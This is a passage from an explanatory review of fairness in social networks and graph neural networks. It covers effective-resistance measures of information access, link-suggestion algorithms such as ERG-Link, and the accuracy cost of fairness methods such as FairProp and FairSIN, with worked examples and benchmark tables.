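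A job transmission can be a coincidence, because the member might have joined the company anyway. The chance of a job transmission was also well below 1% per tie. Still, the experiments are good evidence that a recommender can affect people's careers by changing whom they know. Rajkumar and colleagues do not report effects by gender or ethnicity, so the experiments don't show whether new ties would narrow gaps between groups.

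### Measuring how easily news travels

Information unfairness is a difference between groups in how easily they get information circulating in a network. Measuring it requires a distance between people that reflects how information travels. The length of the shortest path is a crude choice because it doesn't account for the number of routes, and two people with ten routes between them are more likely to hear each other's news than two people with one.

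Effective resistance takes all routes into account. Imagine that every link is an electrical resistor of one ohm. The effective resistance $R_{uv}$ is then the voltage needed to push one unit of current from $u$ to $v$. Resistors in a row add up, while parallel routes lower the total. In the eight-node graph, three routes connect nodes 1 and 5: the direct link, with a resistance of 1, and the paths 1-3-7-5 and 1-4-6-5, with a resistance of 3 each. Together they give

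$$R_{15} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac13 + \frac13} = 0.6$$

Every path from node 2 to node 8 passes through nodes 1 and 5, so $R_{28} = 1 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.6$. This is less than the shortest path length of 3 because there are two detours between nodes 1 and 5.

For larger networks there is a general formula. Let $L = D - A$ be the Laplacian, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, and let $L^\dagger$ be its pseudo-inverse. Then

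$$R_{uv} = L^\dagger_{uu} + L^\dagger_{vv} - 2L^\dagger_{uv}$$

Effective resistance also describes random walks. In a network with $|E|$ links, an ordinary random walk from $u$ takes $2|E|R_{uv}$ steps on average to reach $v$ and return. The round trip from node 2 to node 8 averages about 47 steps.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues use this distance to measure a group's social capital, meaning the advantage that its members get from their position in the network. They define three measures for each person and average them over the group:

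- Isolation is the sum of a person's resistances to everyone else.
- Diameter is the person's largest resistance to anyone.
- Control is the sum of the person's resistances to direct friends only.

Low isolation and diameter are good for a person, and so is high control. A link has the maximum resistance of 1 when no other route connects its two ends, so people with high control have many ties that others can't easily bypass. These are the values for group A in the eight-node graph:

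| Measure | Node 1 | Node 2 | Nodes 3 and 4 | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6.53 | 12.53 | 8.80 | 9.17 |
| Diameter | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
| Control | 3.07 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 |

Group B has the same averages because swapping node 1 with 5, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6 leaves the network unchanged. The two groups are therefore equally isolated, even though the network is homophilic.

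The reverse also happens. In a sample of 3,508 users of Google+, a former social network, 51% of links join two people of the same gender, close to what chance would produce. Yet women's isolation is 564, almost twice the men's 288. Women outnumber men in this sample, but most of the users with very many links are men. Lowering assortativity would not reduce such a gap.

### Why control can only be redistributed

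New links can lower everyone's isolation at once, but they can't raise everyone's control, because total control depends only on the number of people. A spanning tree is a smallest set of links that connects everyone, and in a network of $n$ people it always contains $n-1$ links. The effective resistance of a link equals the chance that a randomly chosen spanning tree contains it, so the effective resistances of all the links add up to $n-1$, however many links there are. Each link's effective resistance counts towards the control of the people at both ends, so total control is $2(n-1)$ and the average is always $2 - 2/n$.

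The eight-node graph has 15 spanning trees. All of them contain the links 1-2 and 5-8, nine contain 1-5, and each of the other six links appears in 11. The resistance is therefore 1 for 1-2 and for 5-8, 0.6 for 1-5, and 11/15 for each of the other six links. The nine resistances add up to 7.

If nodes 2 and 8 become friends, node 2's control rises from 1.00 to 1.44. Node 1 loses 0.40 because node 2 no longer depends on it, and nodes 3 and 4 lose 0.02 each. Equalising control between groups likewise takes some away from the group that has more. That group's members may not miss the control they lose, since their own access to information improves too.

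### How ERG-Link chooses links

ERG-Link, the algorithm that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Compute the isolation of each group and pick the most isolated one.
2. Compute the effective resistance of every pair of people.
3. Among the unlinked pairs with at least one member in that group, link the pair with the largest resistance.
4. Update the resistances and return to step 3 until the planned number of links is complete.

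The update in step 4 is cheap because a new link between $u$ and $v$ changes the pseudo-inverse in a simple way:

$$L^\dagger \leftarrow L^\dagger - \frac{(L^\dagger b)(L^\dagger b)^\top}{1 + R_{uv}}$$

where $b$ is a vector with 1 for $u$, −1 for $v$ and 0 for everyone else. On an ordinary workstation, adding 5,000 links to the Google+ network took 36 minutes.

In the eight-node graph, both groups are equally isolated, so step 1 is a tie. Either way, the first link joins nodes 2 and 8 and lowers each group's isolation from 9.17 to 7.17. These nodes belong to different groups, but ERG-Link doesn't require that. It could also link two women on opposite edges of a network.

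ERG-Link links the most distant pair at each step, which is a sensible rule of thumb but not always the best choice. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues state that this link improves the flow of information in the network more than any other, which is often nearly true. In a chain of ten people, the resistances of all pairs add up to 165. Linking the two ends lowers the total to 82.5, but linking the second person to the ninth lowers it to 81.9, because a shortcut is slightly less effective when attached at the very end of a chain.

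### What the new links achieved

The tests covered three networks, with gender as the sensitive attribute. ERG-Link added 50 links to a Facebook network of 1,034 people and 5,000 each to UNC28 and Google+. Women were the more isolated group in all three.

| Network | Women's isolation | Men's isolation | Gap | Women's excess over men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 221.4 → 138.7 | 179.8 → 128.5 | 41.6 → 10.3 | 23% → 8% |
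| UNC28 | 608.6 → 316.8 | 586.3 → 308.0 | 22.4 → 8.8 | 3.8% → 2.9% |
| Google+ | 564.1 → 145.5 | 287.7 → 108.5 | 276.4 → 37.1 | 96% → 34% |

The gaps fell by 75%, 61% and 87%, and both groups ended up less isolated. But some of this reduction comes from lower resistance overall. If every resistance in a network halved, the gap would halve too, even though women's disadvantage relative to men would be unchanged. This accounts for most of the improvement on UNC28, where the gap was small to begin with and women's relative disadvantage barely changed. The Facebook and Google+ results are much stronger.

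On Google+, other ways of choosing 5,000 links gave very different results:

| Rule for choosing links | Isolation gap |
|---|---|
| No new links | 276.4 |
| Pairs with the smallest resistance | 276.4 |
| Curvature-based rewiring (SDRF) | 276.1 |
| Widening the worst bottleneck (FOSR) | 240.7 |
| Random pairs | 129.4 |
| Pairs with the least similar lists of friends | 86.8 |
| ERG-Link | 37.1 |

Random links did far better than two methods designed to help information flow through GNNs, probably because isolation depends heavily on people with very few friends. A person with $d$ friends has a resistance of at least $1/d$ to everyone else, so someone with a single friend has a resistance of at least 1. The average Google+ user in the sample has 145 friends, which would allow resistances of around 0.01, but the average resistance between a woman and a random user is 0.16. A minority of poorly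 connected women therefore probably accounts for most of the total. Adding 5,000 random links gives each person almost three new friends on average, which lowers the minimum resistance from 1 to about a quarter for someone who had only one friend.

SDRF puts its links elsewhere. It looks for the link with the lowest curvature, a number that is low when both ends of the link have high control:

$$\kappa_{uv} = \frac{4 - B(u) - B(v)}{R_{uv}}$$

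where $B(u)$ is the control of $u$. It then links a neighbour of one end to a neighbour of the other. In the eight-node graph it would start from the link 1-5, between the two best-connected people. On Google+, this rule adds shortcuts around busy parts of the network, where plenty of routes exist already. FOSR targets the one division that slows information down most, which helps if two communities barely touch. The women on Google+ have a different problem, since the sample is well mixed and its poorly connected members are presumably scattered around it.

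The second row of the table matters most for existing platforms, because their recommenders tend to link people who are already close, and adding such links did not change the gap.

This comparison favours ERG-Link because the tests measure the quantity it is designed to reduce. The tests also leave out the most isolated people, those outside the largest connected part of each dataset, because their resistance to everyone in that part is infinite.

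### Weighing the gap against overall access

Earlier studies of information unfairness worked with an access matrix, but as Liu, Zehmakan and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks*, point out, those methods are too slow for large networks. Their own method uses effective resistance. For an advantaged group $S$ and a disadvantaged group $T$, they define unfairness as $U = I_T - I_S$, where $I$ is a group's isolation, and they look for the $k$ new links that minimise

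$$F = (1-\lambda)\,R_G + \lambda\left(I_S^2 + I_T^2\right)$$

Here $R_G$ is half the average isolation of everyone in the network, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the group term. Finding the best set of links is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

The group term does not contain the gap directly. Liu and colleagues chose it because $U$ itself can become negative and is awkward to optimise. Some algebra shows what the term rewards instead:

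$$I_S^2 + I_T^2 = \tfrac12\left[(I_S + I_T)^2 + U^2\right]$$

Most of the term is the overall level of isolation. With the original Google+ figures, the gap accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Moving the two groups from 10 and 11 to 5 and 10 would lower the term from 221 to 125 while widening the gap from 1 to 5. So setting $\lambda = 1$ also rewards lower overall isolation, rather than optimising fairness alone as the paper describes. It does favour the disadvantaged group somewhat, because reducing a large number lowers its square more than reducing a small number by the same amount.

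The weight $\lambda$ is also awkward to set. In the paper's Facebook network of 4,039 people, $R_G$ is around 450 after the new links are added, while the two squared terms total more than a million, so the first term contributes little to the sum even at $\lambda = 0.2$.

The objective worked well in practice. In a network of 1,222 political blogs, fifty new links lowered the gap from 56 to 24 with $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the groups, and to 4 with $\lambda = 1$. On the Facebook network, the gap fell from 67 to 45 with $\lambda = 0$ and to 20 with $\lambda = 1$. Overall access was only slightly worse, with $R_G$ ending at 451 instead of 447.

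The simplest version of the method tries every possible link at each step and failed to finish within five days on networks of more than about 13,000 people. The fast version treats each person as a point in a space with many dimensions, arranged so that the squared distance between two points approximates the benefit of linking those people. The best link then joins the two points that are furthest apart. These always lie on the outer boundary of the set of points, so the algorithm compares only a small group of people. For a LinkedIn network of 3.2 million members, this group contained between 220 and 410 people, depending on the precision, and the algorithm took between five hours and two days. Where both versions finished, their results differed by about 5% at most.

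### When the source is known

ERG-Link and the method of Liu and colleagues treat everyone as a possible source of news. *Maximizing Fair Content Spread via Edge Suggestion in Social Networks* (Swift, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the platform knows where the content starts, for example with an employer or a health service. Each link passes content on with a fixed probability $p$. The model counts only the most likely path, so a person $d$ steps from the nearest source receives the content with probability $p^d$. The platform may suggest up to $k$ links per person from a list of candidates. It should choose them so that the content reaches as many people as possible while the average probability of receiving it is the same in every group.

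Swift and colleagues prove that finding even one set of suggestions that meets this condition exactly is NP-complete with just two groups. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee even an approximately best solution. In the network they construct for the proof, group 2 has $k$ members next to the source and all its other members two steps away. Group 1 has no connection to the source, but any of its members may receive a suggested link to it. The groups are equal only if $k$ members of group 1 get a link and every other member is a friend of one of them. Choosing these $k$ members is the dominating set problem, which is known to be hard. Swift and colleagues instead name vertex cover, which doesn't fit, because among three mutual friends one link to the source is enough for equality, but a vertex cover needs two people. The theorem still holds if dominating set replaces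 vertex cover in the proof.

The practical algorithm first relaxes the problem by letting the platform suggest fractions of links, which turns the task into a linear program that standard software can solve. It then treats each fraction as the probability of suggesting the whole link and draws the suggestions at random. After many draws, it keeps those that are close to the fairest and picks the one with the widest spread. If a perfectly fair solution exists, the expected spread is at least 63% of the best possible one, and no group's expected share is more than 8.6 times another's. The second guarantee is too weak to establish that the results are fair in practice, so experiments are needed to test this.

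The experiments used gender as the attribute, set $p = 0.5$, and drew candidate links mainly from friends of friends. On artificial networks of 500 people with three sources, the groups' chances of receiving the content initially differed by 34%. The algorithm cut this difference to 0.3% and raised the spread by 82%. The competing method that increased spread the most raised it by 52% and left a difference of 26%. Without the fairness condition, the algorithm's gain in spread was about 1.25 times as large.

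For large networks, a faster version starts with the people around the sources, solves a small problem there and then works outwards. On a sample of 500,000 Pokec users with ten sources, it reduced the difference between men and women from 3.9% to 0.04% and raised the spread by 43%. This was a single run of about 20 hours, and no competing method finished within a day. The result shows that the method works at that size, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would handle a severe divide, because the initial difference was small.

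Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023), in *Improving Fairness in Information Exposure by Adding Links*, drop the assumption that the source is fixed. An advertiser with a few free samples will usually give them to the people who spread the word furthest, regardless of which groups hear it. The platform must add links so that this selfish choice also serves the worst-off group well. Because new links can change whom the advertiser picks, the platform has to anticipate that choice. The exact problem is even harder than the one Swift and colleagues study, so Becker and colleagues assume that the advertiser uses the standard greedy algorithm, and they choose links with heuristics. In networks with thousands of people, a few new links were enough for the greedy advertiser to reach the worst-off group better than algorithms designed to choose recipients fairly.

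### Different assumptions, different links

The choice between these models affects which users a platform would introduce to each other. Suppose a job ad starts at node 8 in the eight-node graph and passes along each link with probability 0.5. The table gives the average chance that a node other than 8 receives the ad, and the isolation of each group.

| New link | Ad reaches A | Ad reaches B | Isolation of A | Isolation of B |
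|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 33% | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| 1-8 | 31% | 33% | 8.09 | 7.36 |
| 2-8 | 25% | 33% | 7.17 | 7.17 |

For this ad, the link 1-8 is clearly better, because node 1 can pass the news to the rest of group A. But it creates a gap in isolation between the groups where there was none, since node 8 gains a second friend while node 2 still has only one. ERG-Link instead adds the link 2-8, which keeps the groups equal for news in general but does less for this ad. A platform that chose links to suit one employer's ad might need a different link for another employer's.

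The gap between the groups also depends on $p$, the probability of passing news on. With $p = 0.1$ instead of 0.5, the ad reaches 0.3% of group A and 4% of group B before any links are added, so B's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 12. Few platforms could choose a single correct value of $p$, because it probably differs between types of news, such as job ads and jokes.

Effective resistance needs no such parameter, but its random-walk model is a less natural picture of how information spreads. A random walker is in one place at a time, whereas someone with news can tell ten friends at once. Adding a link can also lower the resistance between two nodes while lengthening the random walk between them. The new link 2-8 lowers the resistance between nodes 1 and 3 from 0.733 to 0.722, but a round trip between them now takes a walker 14.4 steps on average instead of 13.2, because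 there are more possible detours. Resistance is a reasonable general measure of how many good routes connect two people. These studies assume that it also indicates who hears about a job, but none of them tested this by following real information.

Both models also treat every person as equally worth reaching. Sophia may gain more from one link to an engineering manager than from ten links to people outside her field, but a measure based only on the network's shape can't reflect that difference.

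### Would people accept the suggestions?

A suggested link affects the network only if both people accept it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues add every chosen link as if both people had accepted. Both Swift and colleagues and Liu and colleagues leave acceptance to future work. The results above are therefore upper limits on what the same number of suggestions would achieve.

The problem is worst for ERG-Link, which looks for the two people with the fewest good routes between them. These two will often have no friend in common and may see no reason to connect. Swift and colleagues mostly avoid this by choosing among friends of friends, but this rules out some of the most useful links, such as the one between nodes 2 and 8, which share no friend.

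The LinkedIn experiments are only partly reassuring. Most members did take up suggestions, but LinkedIn's recommender ranks candidates partly by how likely the member is to send an invitation and how likely the other person is to accept it. The members who saw the suggestions were also slightly younger than others and looked for jobs more actively. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite the study as a reason for users to welcome distant contacts. This fits the finding that ties with the least messaging led to the most jobs, but conflicts with the finding that ties with a moderate number of mutual contacts led to more jobs than ties with none.

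Suggesting a link with a smaller benefit can therefore be better if people are more likely to accept it. In the eight-node graph, the link 2-8 lowers group A's isolation by 2.00 and the link 1-8 lowers it by 1.08. If people accept 1-8 more than about 1.9 times as often as 2-8, suggesting 1-8 helps group A more on average, although it helps group B even more. None of the three algorithms makes this comparison, but a platform could make it by multiplying each link's benefit by its predicted chance of acceptance.

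Swift et al. and Liu et al. mention a simpler remedy, suggesting more links than needed. This works if refusals are random. Suppose instead that people accept 30% of within-group suggestions and 10% of cross-group ones. A platform that sends 5,000 of each will gain 1,500 within-group links and 500 cross-group links. Three quarters of the new links are then within groups, and a recommender retrained on them will learn that pattern. Sending twice as many suggestions would double both numbers and leave the proportion the same.

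Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues propose mixing distant suggestions with the usual close ones, which would at least keep the list useful to people who ignore strangers. A platform could run an experiment like LinkedIn's to find out how many of the distant suggestions people would accept. It would randomly vary the mix and record acceptances and job applications separately for each group.

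## What rewiring costs in accuracy

Links that reveal a person's group can also help predict the label, so deleting them can make a model fairer but less accurate.

Suppose a person has two features, one that predicts their label and one that predicts their group, each with 69% accuracy. The person has nine friends, who all share their label, and eight of whom also share their group. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, averaging each feature over the person and these friends raises accuracy to 94% for the label and 90% for the group. Deleting six of the eight within-group links lowers accuracy for the group back to 69%, but it also lowers accuracy for the label to 84%.

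### When the cost should be near zero

Deleting links doesn't reduce accuracy if friends' features don't help to predict the label. The loss in accuracy can also be small if some links help to predict the label and others reveal the group, because rewiring could then delete only those that reveal the group. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tried this, but their method has to guess the labels before it can tell which links to delete.

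Another condition concerns the labels themselves. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of two groups with a positive label, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ the groups' shares of the population. Any yes-or-no predictor with a parity gap of zero then has

$$\text{error rate} \ge \min(\pi_0, \pi_1)\cdot\left|p_0 - p_1\right|$$

because it has to select the same share of both groups. If 50% of men and 30% of women in equally large groups suit a job, parity forces errors on at least 10% of people. In the Sport dataset, where race almost determines whether an athlete plays baseball, the figure would be above 40% with groups of equal size. If the two shares are equal, parity and perfect accuracy are compatible.

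Models are rarely near this limit. A model with 68% accuracy already makes many errors, and it can often close its parity gap by making different errors rather than more errors.

### The October 2026 comparison

In October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar compared their own method, FairProp, with a wide range of others. These are their link prediction results for the rewiring and reweighting methods, averaged over 20 runs:

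| Method | Cora AUC | Cora parity gap | PubMed AUC | PubMed parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model (APPNP) | 0.908 | 0.031 | 0.957 | 0.081 |
| Fairwalk | 0.908 | 0.024 | 0.961 | 0.071 |
| FairDrop | 0.922 | 0.022 | 0.967 | 0.060 |
| FairAdj | 0.915 | 0.019 | 0.969 | 0.050 |
| EDITS | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.966 | 0.028 |
| FairEdit | 0.799 | 0.015 | 0.914 | 0.004 |
| FairWire | 0.811 | 0.000 | 0.917 | 0.001 |
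| FairProp | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.942 | 0.003 |

The table can't show how much accuracy is lost by deleting or reweighting links, because it doesn't include each method's own model trained on the original links. On PubMed, FairDrop, FairAdj and EDITS all appear fairer and more accurate than the unmodified model, but that model is APPNP, the GNN on which FairProp builds. Kariotakis and Konar ran the other methods with their original code and published settings where these existed, and name no common backbone. FairAdj, for example, was designed around a variational autoencoder. Even Fairwalk, which does no message passing, has a higher AUC than APPNP on PubMed.

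The sensitive attribute is also artificial. Kariotakis and Konar numbered the topics and grouped papers by whether their topic's number was odd or even. So most within-group pairs on Cora have different topics and little reason to cite each other. If all topics were equally common, only 28% of within-group pairs on Cora would share a topic, compared with 60% on PubMed. This helps explain why the gaps are larger on PubMed, and why all are far smaller than in earlier tests that used the topic itself as the sensitive attribute.

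The ranking of the methods depends on how much lost accuracy one accepts. Kariotakis and Konar point out that among methods that keep at least 98% of APPNP's AUC, FairProp has the smallest gap on Cora, PubMed and Citeseer. If the limit is 99%, FairProp falls just below it on all three networks, and EDITS has the smallest gap on each. On PubMed, FairProp's gap is 0.025 smaller than that of EDITS, but its AUC is 0.024 lower, and one cannot tell from the data whether that is a good exchange.

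A near-zero parity gap also doesn't guarantee less biased recommendations, because the gap depends on the size of the scores, while AUC depends only on their order. On the eight-node graph, a predictor that gives 0.51 to every real link and 0.49 to every other pair has an AUC of 1 and a gap of only 0.006. A recommender that displayed its top-ranked pairs would still reproduce the network exactly. Some of the small gaps in the table could come from scores that moved closer together.

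### The same model with and without reweighting

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner estimate of how much accuracy is lost with two methods. It compares DeepWalk with its reweighted versions, Fairwalk and CrossWalk, at predicting people's labels. The table gives AUC in percent, with the parity gap in percentage points in brackets. Recidivism is the bail dataset, and the two AMiner networks link researchers who co-wrote papers.

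| Dataset | DeepWalk | Fairwalk | CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 66.5 (5.5) | 64.9 (0.6) | 59.0 (1.8) |
| Pokec-n | 61.9 (5.9) | 61.5 (0.3) | 63.0 (0.2) |
| German credit | 56.9 (10.4) | 54.1 (3.4) | 51.4 (0.4) |
| Credit default | 53.6 (6.7) | 55.5 (6.2) | 54.5 (6.4) |
| Recidivism | 87.2 (6.5) | 72.1 (4.7) | 82.9 (5.1) |
| AMiner-S | 73.6 (6.8) | 65.4 (3.1) | 64.4 (3.6) |
| AMiner-L | 82.7 (6.4) | 88.7 (4.3) | 89.7 (5.6) |

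The gap narrowed in every case. AUC fell by about 3 points on average with Fairwalk and 2.5 with CrossWalk, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 7, so the average is a poor guide to any particular network. On Recidivism, Fairwalk lowered AUC by 15 points and narrowed the gap by less than 2.

The tiny average gaps on the Pokec samples probably understate the gaps in individual runs. Fairwalk's gap on Pokec-n has a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 2.12 over three runs, but three non-negative numbers with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.5. Most likely some runs favoured one region and some the other, so the differences cancelled in the average. The gap in a single run may have been closer to 2 points, which would still be well below DeepWalk's 5.9.

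### FairProp leaves the links alone

If links carry useful information, one option is to keep them all and correct what message passing does with them. FairProp starts from APPNP, which first turns each person's features into a representation with a small neural network and then spreads these representations through the graph. After every spreading step, FairProp moves each person's representation by the difference between the overall average and the average of that person's group:

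$$H^{(t+1)} = P\left[(1-\gamma)\,S H^{(t)} + \gamma H^{(0)}\right], \qquad P:\; h_v \leftarrow h_v + \bar h - \bar h_{S(v)}$$

Here $H^{(0)}$ contains the starting representations, $S$ is a normalised adjacency matrix, and $\gamma$, usually 0.1, sets how much of the starting representation each person keeps. The shift makes all group averages equal, so the representation gap is zero after each of the ten steps. The shift takes little computation because it needs only one average per group. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the procedure converges to a unique solution.

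On the eight-node graph, one round of plain averaging left the groups with means of 6.15 and −6.15. Subtracting each group's mean from its nodes' values changes nodes 1 to 4 from 5.6, 11, 4 and 4 to −0.55, 4.85, −2.15 and −2.15, and group B gets the same values with opposite signs. The parity gap for pairs falls from 1.00 to 0.02, but AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This graph is a harsh test because its only feature contains little besides group membership, but it shows that accuracy can fall even when no links are removed.

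The same is true of PubMed, where FairProp kept every citation and still lost 0.015 of AUC. Part of the loss that researchers attribute to rewiring therefore comes from parity itself. If group membership helps predict links, removing its influence makes predictions worse, whichever part of the model removes it.

The cost was lower when FairProp predicted people's labels:

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, APPNP → FairProp | Parity gap, APPNP → FairProp |
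|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | Age | 80.9 → 80.8 | 3.5 → 0.4 |
| Recidivism | Race | 67.1 → 66.8 | 18.4 → 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | Gender | 67.6 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 |

These before-and-after comparisons are fair because both versions use the same backbone. On Recidivism, EDITS and FairEdit had gaps of about 19 points, no smaller than that of the unmodified APPNP. When predicting how complete Pokec-n users' profiles were, FairProp removed a difference of 0.152 between the predictions for men and women without increasing the average error, so that difference had evidently not made the model more accurate. On German credit scores, by contrast, the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481. Allowing a small difference between the group averages reduced it to 0.448.

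Kariotakis and Konar also derive upper limits on the parity gap. For link prediction with two groups of equal size, their limit simplifies to

$$\Delta_{DP}^{link} \le \tfrac12\, Q\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2\left(\delta + s_0 + s_1\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the representation gap, $s_0$ and $s_1$ measure the spread within each group, and $Q$ and $\Sigma$ have the same meaning as in Li and colleagues' theorem. Label prediction has a similar limit. For predicting a number with a linear final layer, the spread drops out, so equal averages guarantee a gap of exactly zero.

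In link prediction, the remaining spread can make the limit on the gap useless. For the eight-node graph after the shift, the limit is 14, although a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Kariotakis and Konar also tried shrinking the spread. The gap reached zero only after AUC had collapsed, because the representations had all moved towards a single point.

They also argue for correcting after every step rather than once at the end. A single correction moves every member of a group by the same amount and moves the smaller group further. In their simulated network of 40 minority and 240 majority members, the minority covers 86% of the distance between the groups. They object that this meets a fairness criterion by burdening the minority. With repeated correction, people who have many cross-group ties move less and people deep inside their group move more. But if everyone has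 the same number of ties, the minority's average shift is the same under both procedures, and FairProp only changes how that shift is distributed among minority members.

FairProp's results imply that reducing the parity gap is a weak reason to edit a training graph, since a correction that takes little computation can do the same without changing any links. However, FairProp requires everyone's group membership whenever it makes predictions, whereas FairDrop uses that information only to edit the graph during training.

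### FairSIN adds information instead of filtering it

Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *FairSIN*, object to deleting links and masking features because both also filter out information that has nothing to do with the sensitive attribute. They propose to cancel the attribute by adding something to each person's features:

$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \delta \cdot \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

The MLP is a small neural network that learns to predict the average features of a person's friends in the other group. FairSIN needs this estimate because many people have no such friends. In Pokec-n, the average user has 16.5 ties, only 0.73 of them to the other region. FairSIN trains the MLP on users who have cross-group friends so that it can make a correction for everyone else.

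A simpler version, FairSIN-G, is plain reweighting. It multiplies the weight of every cross-group link by $1 + \delta$. FairSIN-F uses the formula above once, before training. The full method applies it in every layer and adds an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute. With a GCN, the accuracies were as follows, with parity gaps in brackets:

| Method | Bail | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
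|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 87.6 (6.9) | 68.6 (3.8) | 66.8 (4.0) |
| FairSIN-G (reweighting) | 85.6 (6.6) | 68.2 (2.6) | 65.7 (3.5) |
| FairSIN-F (added features) | 87.6 (5.5) | 68.0 (1.2) | 66.4 (2.5) |
| Adversary alone | 87.3 (5.9) | 68.4 (2.5) | 65.9 (2.0) |
| Full FairSIN | 87.7 (4.6) | 69.3 (0.6) | 67.8 (1.5) |

Adding features narrowed the gap more than reweighting on all three datasets. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument, especially on Pokec, where reweighting can't help users without cross-group friends. The full method was more accurate than the plain GCN by at most one point, but the five runs varied by up to about a point. On Pokec-z, the adversary alone left a smaller gap than the added features alone, so the results don't clearly support the claim that the added features matter most.

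Adding information to people's features can also erase information already there. On the eight-node graph, nodes 1, 3 and 4 have the features 12, 10 and 8, and their friends in group B have −12, −10 and −8. The MLP would learn to flip the sign, so with $\delta = 1$ every person's feature would become zero. This would remove the differences within each group as well as the difference between the groups. FairSIN avoids losing accuracy only if people's cross-group friends differ from them in more than group membership, or if $\delta$ is small enough to preserve some of the differences between people.

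### Rewiring for accuracy can reinforce bias

Most work on graph rewiring is usually concerned with over-squashing rather than fairness. Each extra layer of a GNN can multiply the number of people whose information has to fit into the same short list of numbers, and where many routes pass through a few links, little information from the far side gets through. A related problem, over-smoothing, arises when repeated averaging makes everyone's representation alike. Classical rewiring methods such as SDRF and FOSR add links around bottlenecks to improve accuracy.

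*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring* (Wang, Fesser and Weber, 2026) found that rewiring methods designed to improve accuracy do so, but also reinforce existing bias in the links and reduce fairness. Rewiring for fairness can also lower accuracy.

To show this, Wang, Fesser and Weber introduced a measure of topological bias that separates the effect of the links from that of the features. An ordinary parity gap mixes the two, so it would not have shown that the links alone created the difference in the earlier example with one engineer in each group. The new measure lets researchers compare a graph before and after rewiring, whatever its features contain. They then added a fairness constraint to the classical methods to limit topological bias, and report that the combination balances fairness and accuracy effectively.

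Classical rewiring can add links between groups as well as within them. In the eight-node graph, SDRF would join a friend of node 1 to a friend of node 5. Unless one of those friends is node 1 or node 5 itself, the two belong to different groups, so the new link would lower assortativity. Bias is more likely to grow if the bottlenecks lie inside groups.

The accuracy gains may not come from relieving over-squashing. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, found little over-squashing in common node classification benchmarks, and the effects of rewiring there were largely unrelated to it. Perhaps the new links help by joining people with the same label. If labels correlate with the sensitive groups, many of those links will also join people in the same group, which would explain the bias that Wang, Fesser and Weber observed.

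### Benchmarks on which the links are worthless

A study can only measure how much accuracy is lost by removing links if those links were useful. Qian and colleagues showed that the links in several standard datasets were not. The table compares an MLP with a GCN and with NIFTY, which perturbs features and drops links. The MLP ignores all links, which is equivalent to deleting every one. The figures are accuracies, with parity gaps in brackets.

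| Dataset | MLP (no links) | GCN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 88.1 (0.8) | 84.5 (7.4) | 77.7 (5.0) |
| Credit default | 76.9 (2.3) | 73.6 (11.5) | 73.5 (8.6) |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 (2.8) | 69.4 (4.8) | 64.5 (3.5) |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 (6.6) | 70.2 (7.8) | 65.6 (5.7) |

On the bail and credit data, deleting every link made predictions more accurate and fairer. These links join people with similar records, so they repeat information already in the features. A rewiring method that improves on a GCN on these datasets may only be undoing harm that the artificial links caused.

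On the Pokec samples, using the links raises accuracy by three to four points, so a trade-off is possible. NIFTY lost more accuracy than the links had added. On Pokec-z it was less accurate than the MLP and had a larger gap, so the MLP, which ignores the network, was the better choice. Few papers on fair rewiring include this comparison.

A model can also appear accurate and fair by approving nearly everyone. If 70% of applicants are good credit risks, a model that approves everyone has an accuracy of 70%, an F1 score of 82% and no parity gap. In Qian and colleagues' tests on the German credit data, FairGNN, the adversarial method of Dai and Wang, had the same accuracy and F1 score and a gap of 1.8 points, so it was probably approving nearly everyone. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FairGSE*, therefore argue that researchers should check false positives, such as loans to people who will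 default, as well as limit the loss of accuracy. Their method produced 39% fewer false positives than earlier fairness-aware GNNs at a similar level of fairness.

Newer benchmarks offer more variety. *TopoFair* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) generates link prediction graphs with adjustable structural biases, and *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses networks from databases of linked facts, known as knowledge graphs. The trade-offs in the knowledge graphs differed from those in older datasets, which is another reason not to assume that an accuracy loss measured on one kind of network applies to another.

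### Tuning and stopping rules

Even on the same dataset, the measured loss of accuracy depends on how well researchers tuned the baseline model. On Pokec-z, Dong, Wang and colleagues measured an AUC of 69.5% for FairGNN and 64.2% for a plain GNN, so fairness seemed to improve accuracy by about five points. Qian and colleagues measured 70.7% for FairGNN and 74.9% for a plain GCN, a loss of about four points. FairGNN's AUC was nearly the same in both studies, so whether it appears to raise or lower accuracy depends on the baseline. Reported results for rewiring methods vary at least as much. FairAdj's AUC on Cora was 0.915 in Kariotakis and Konar's comparison and about 0.57 in *FairEGM*.

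The moment at which training stops matters too. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on the German credit data and chose the final model by three different rules:

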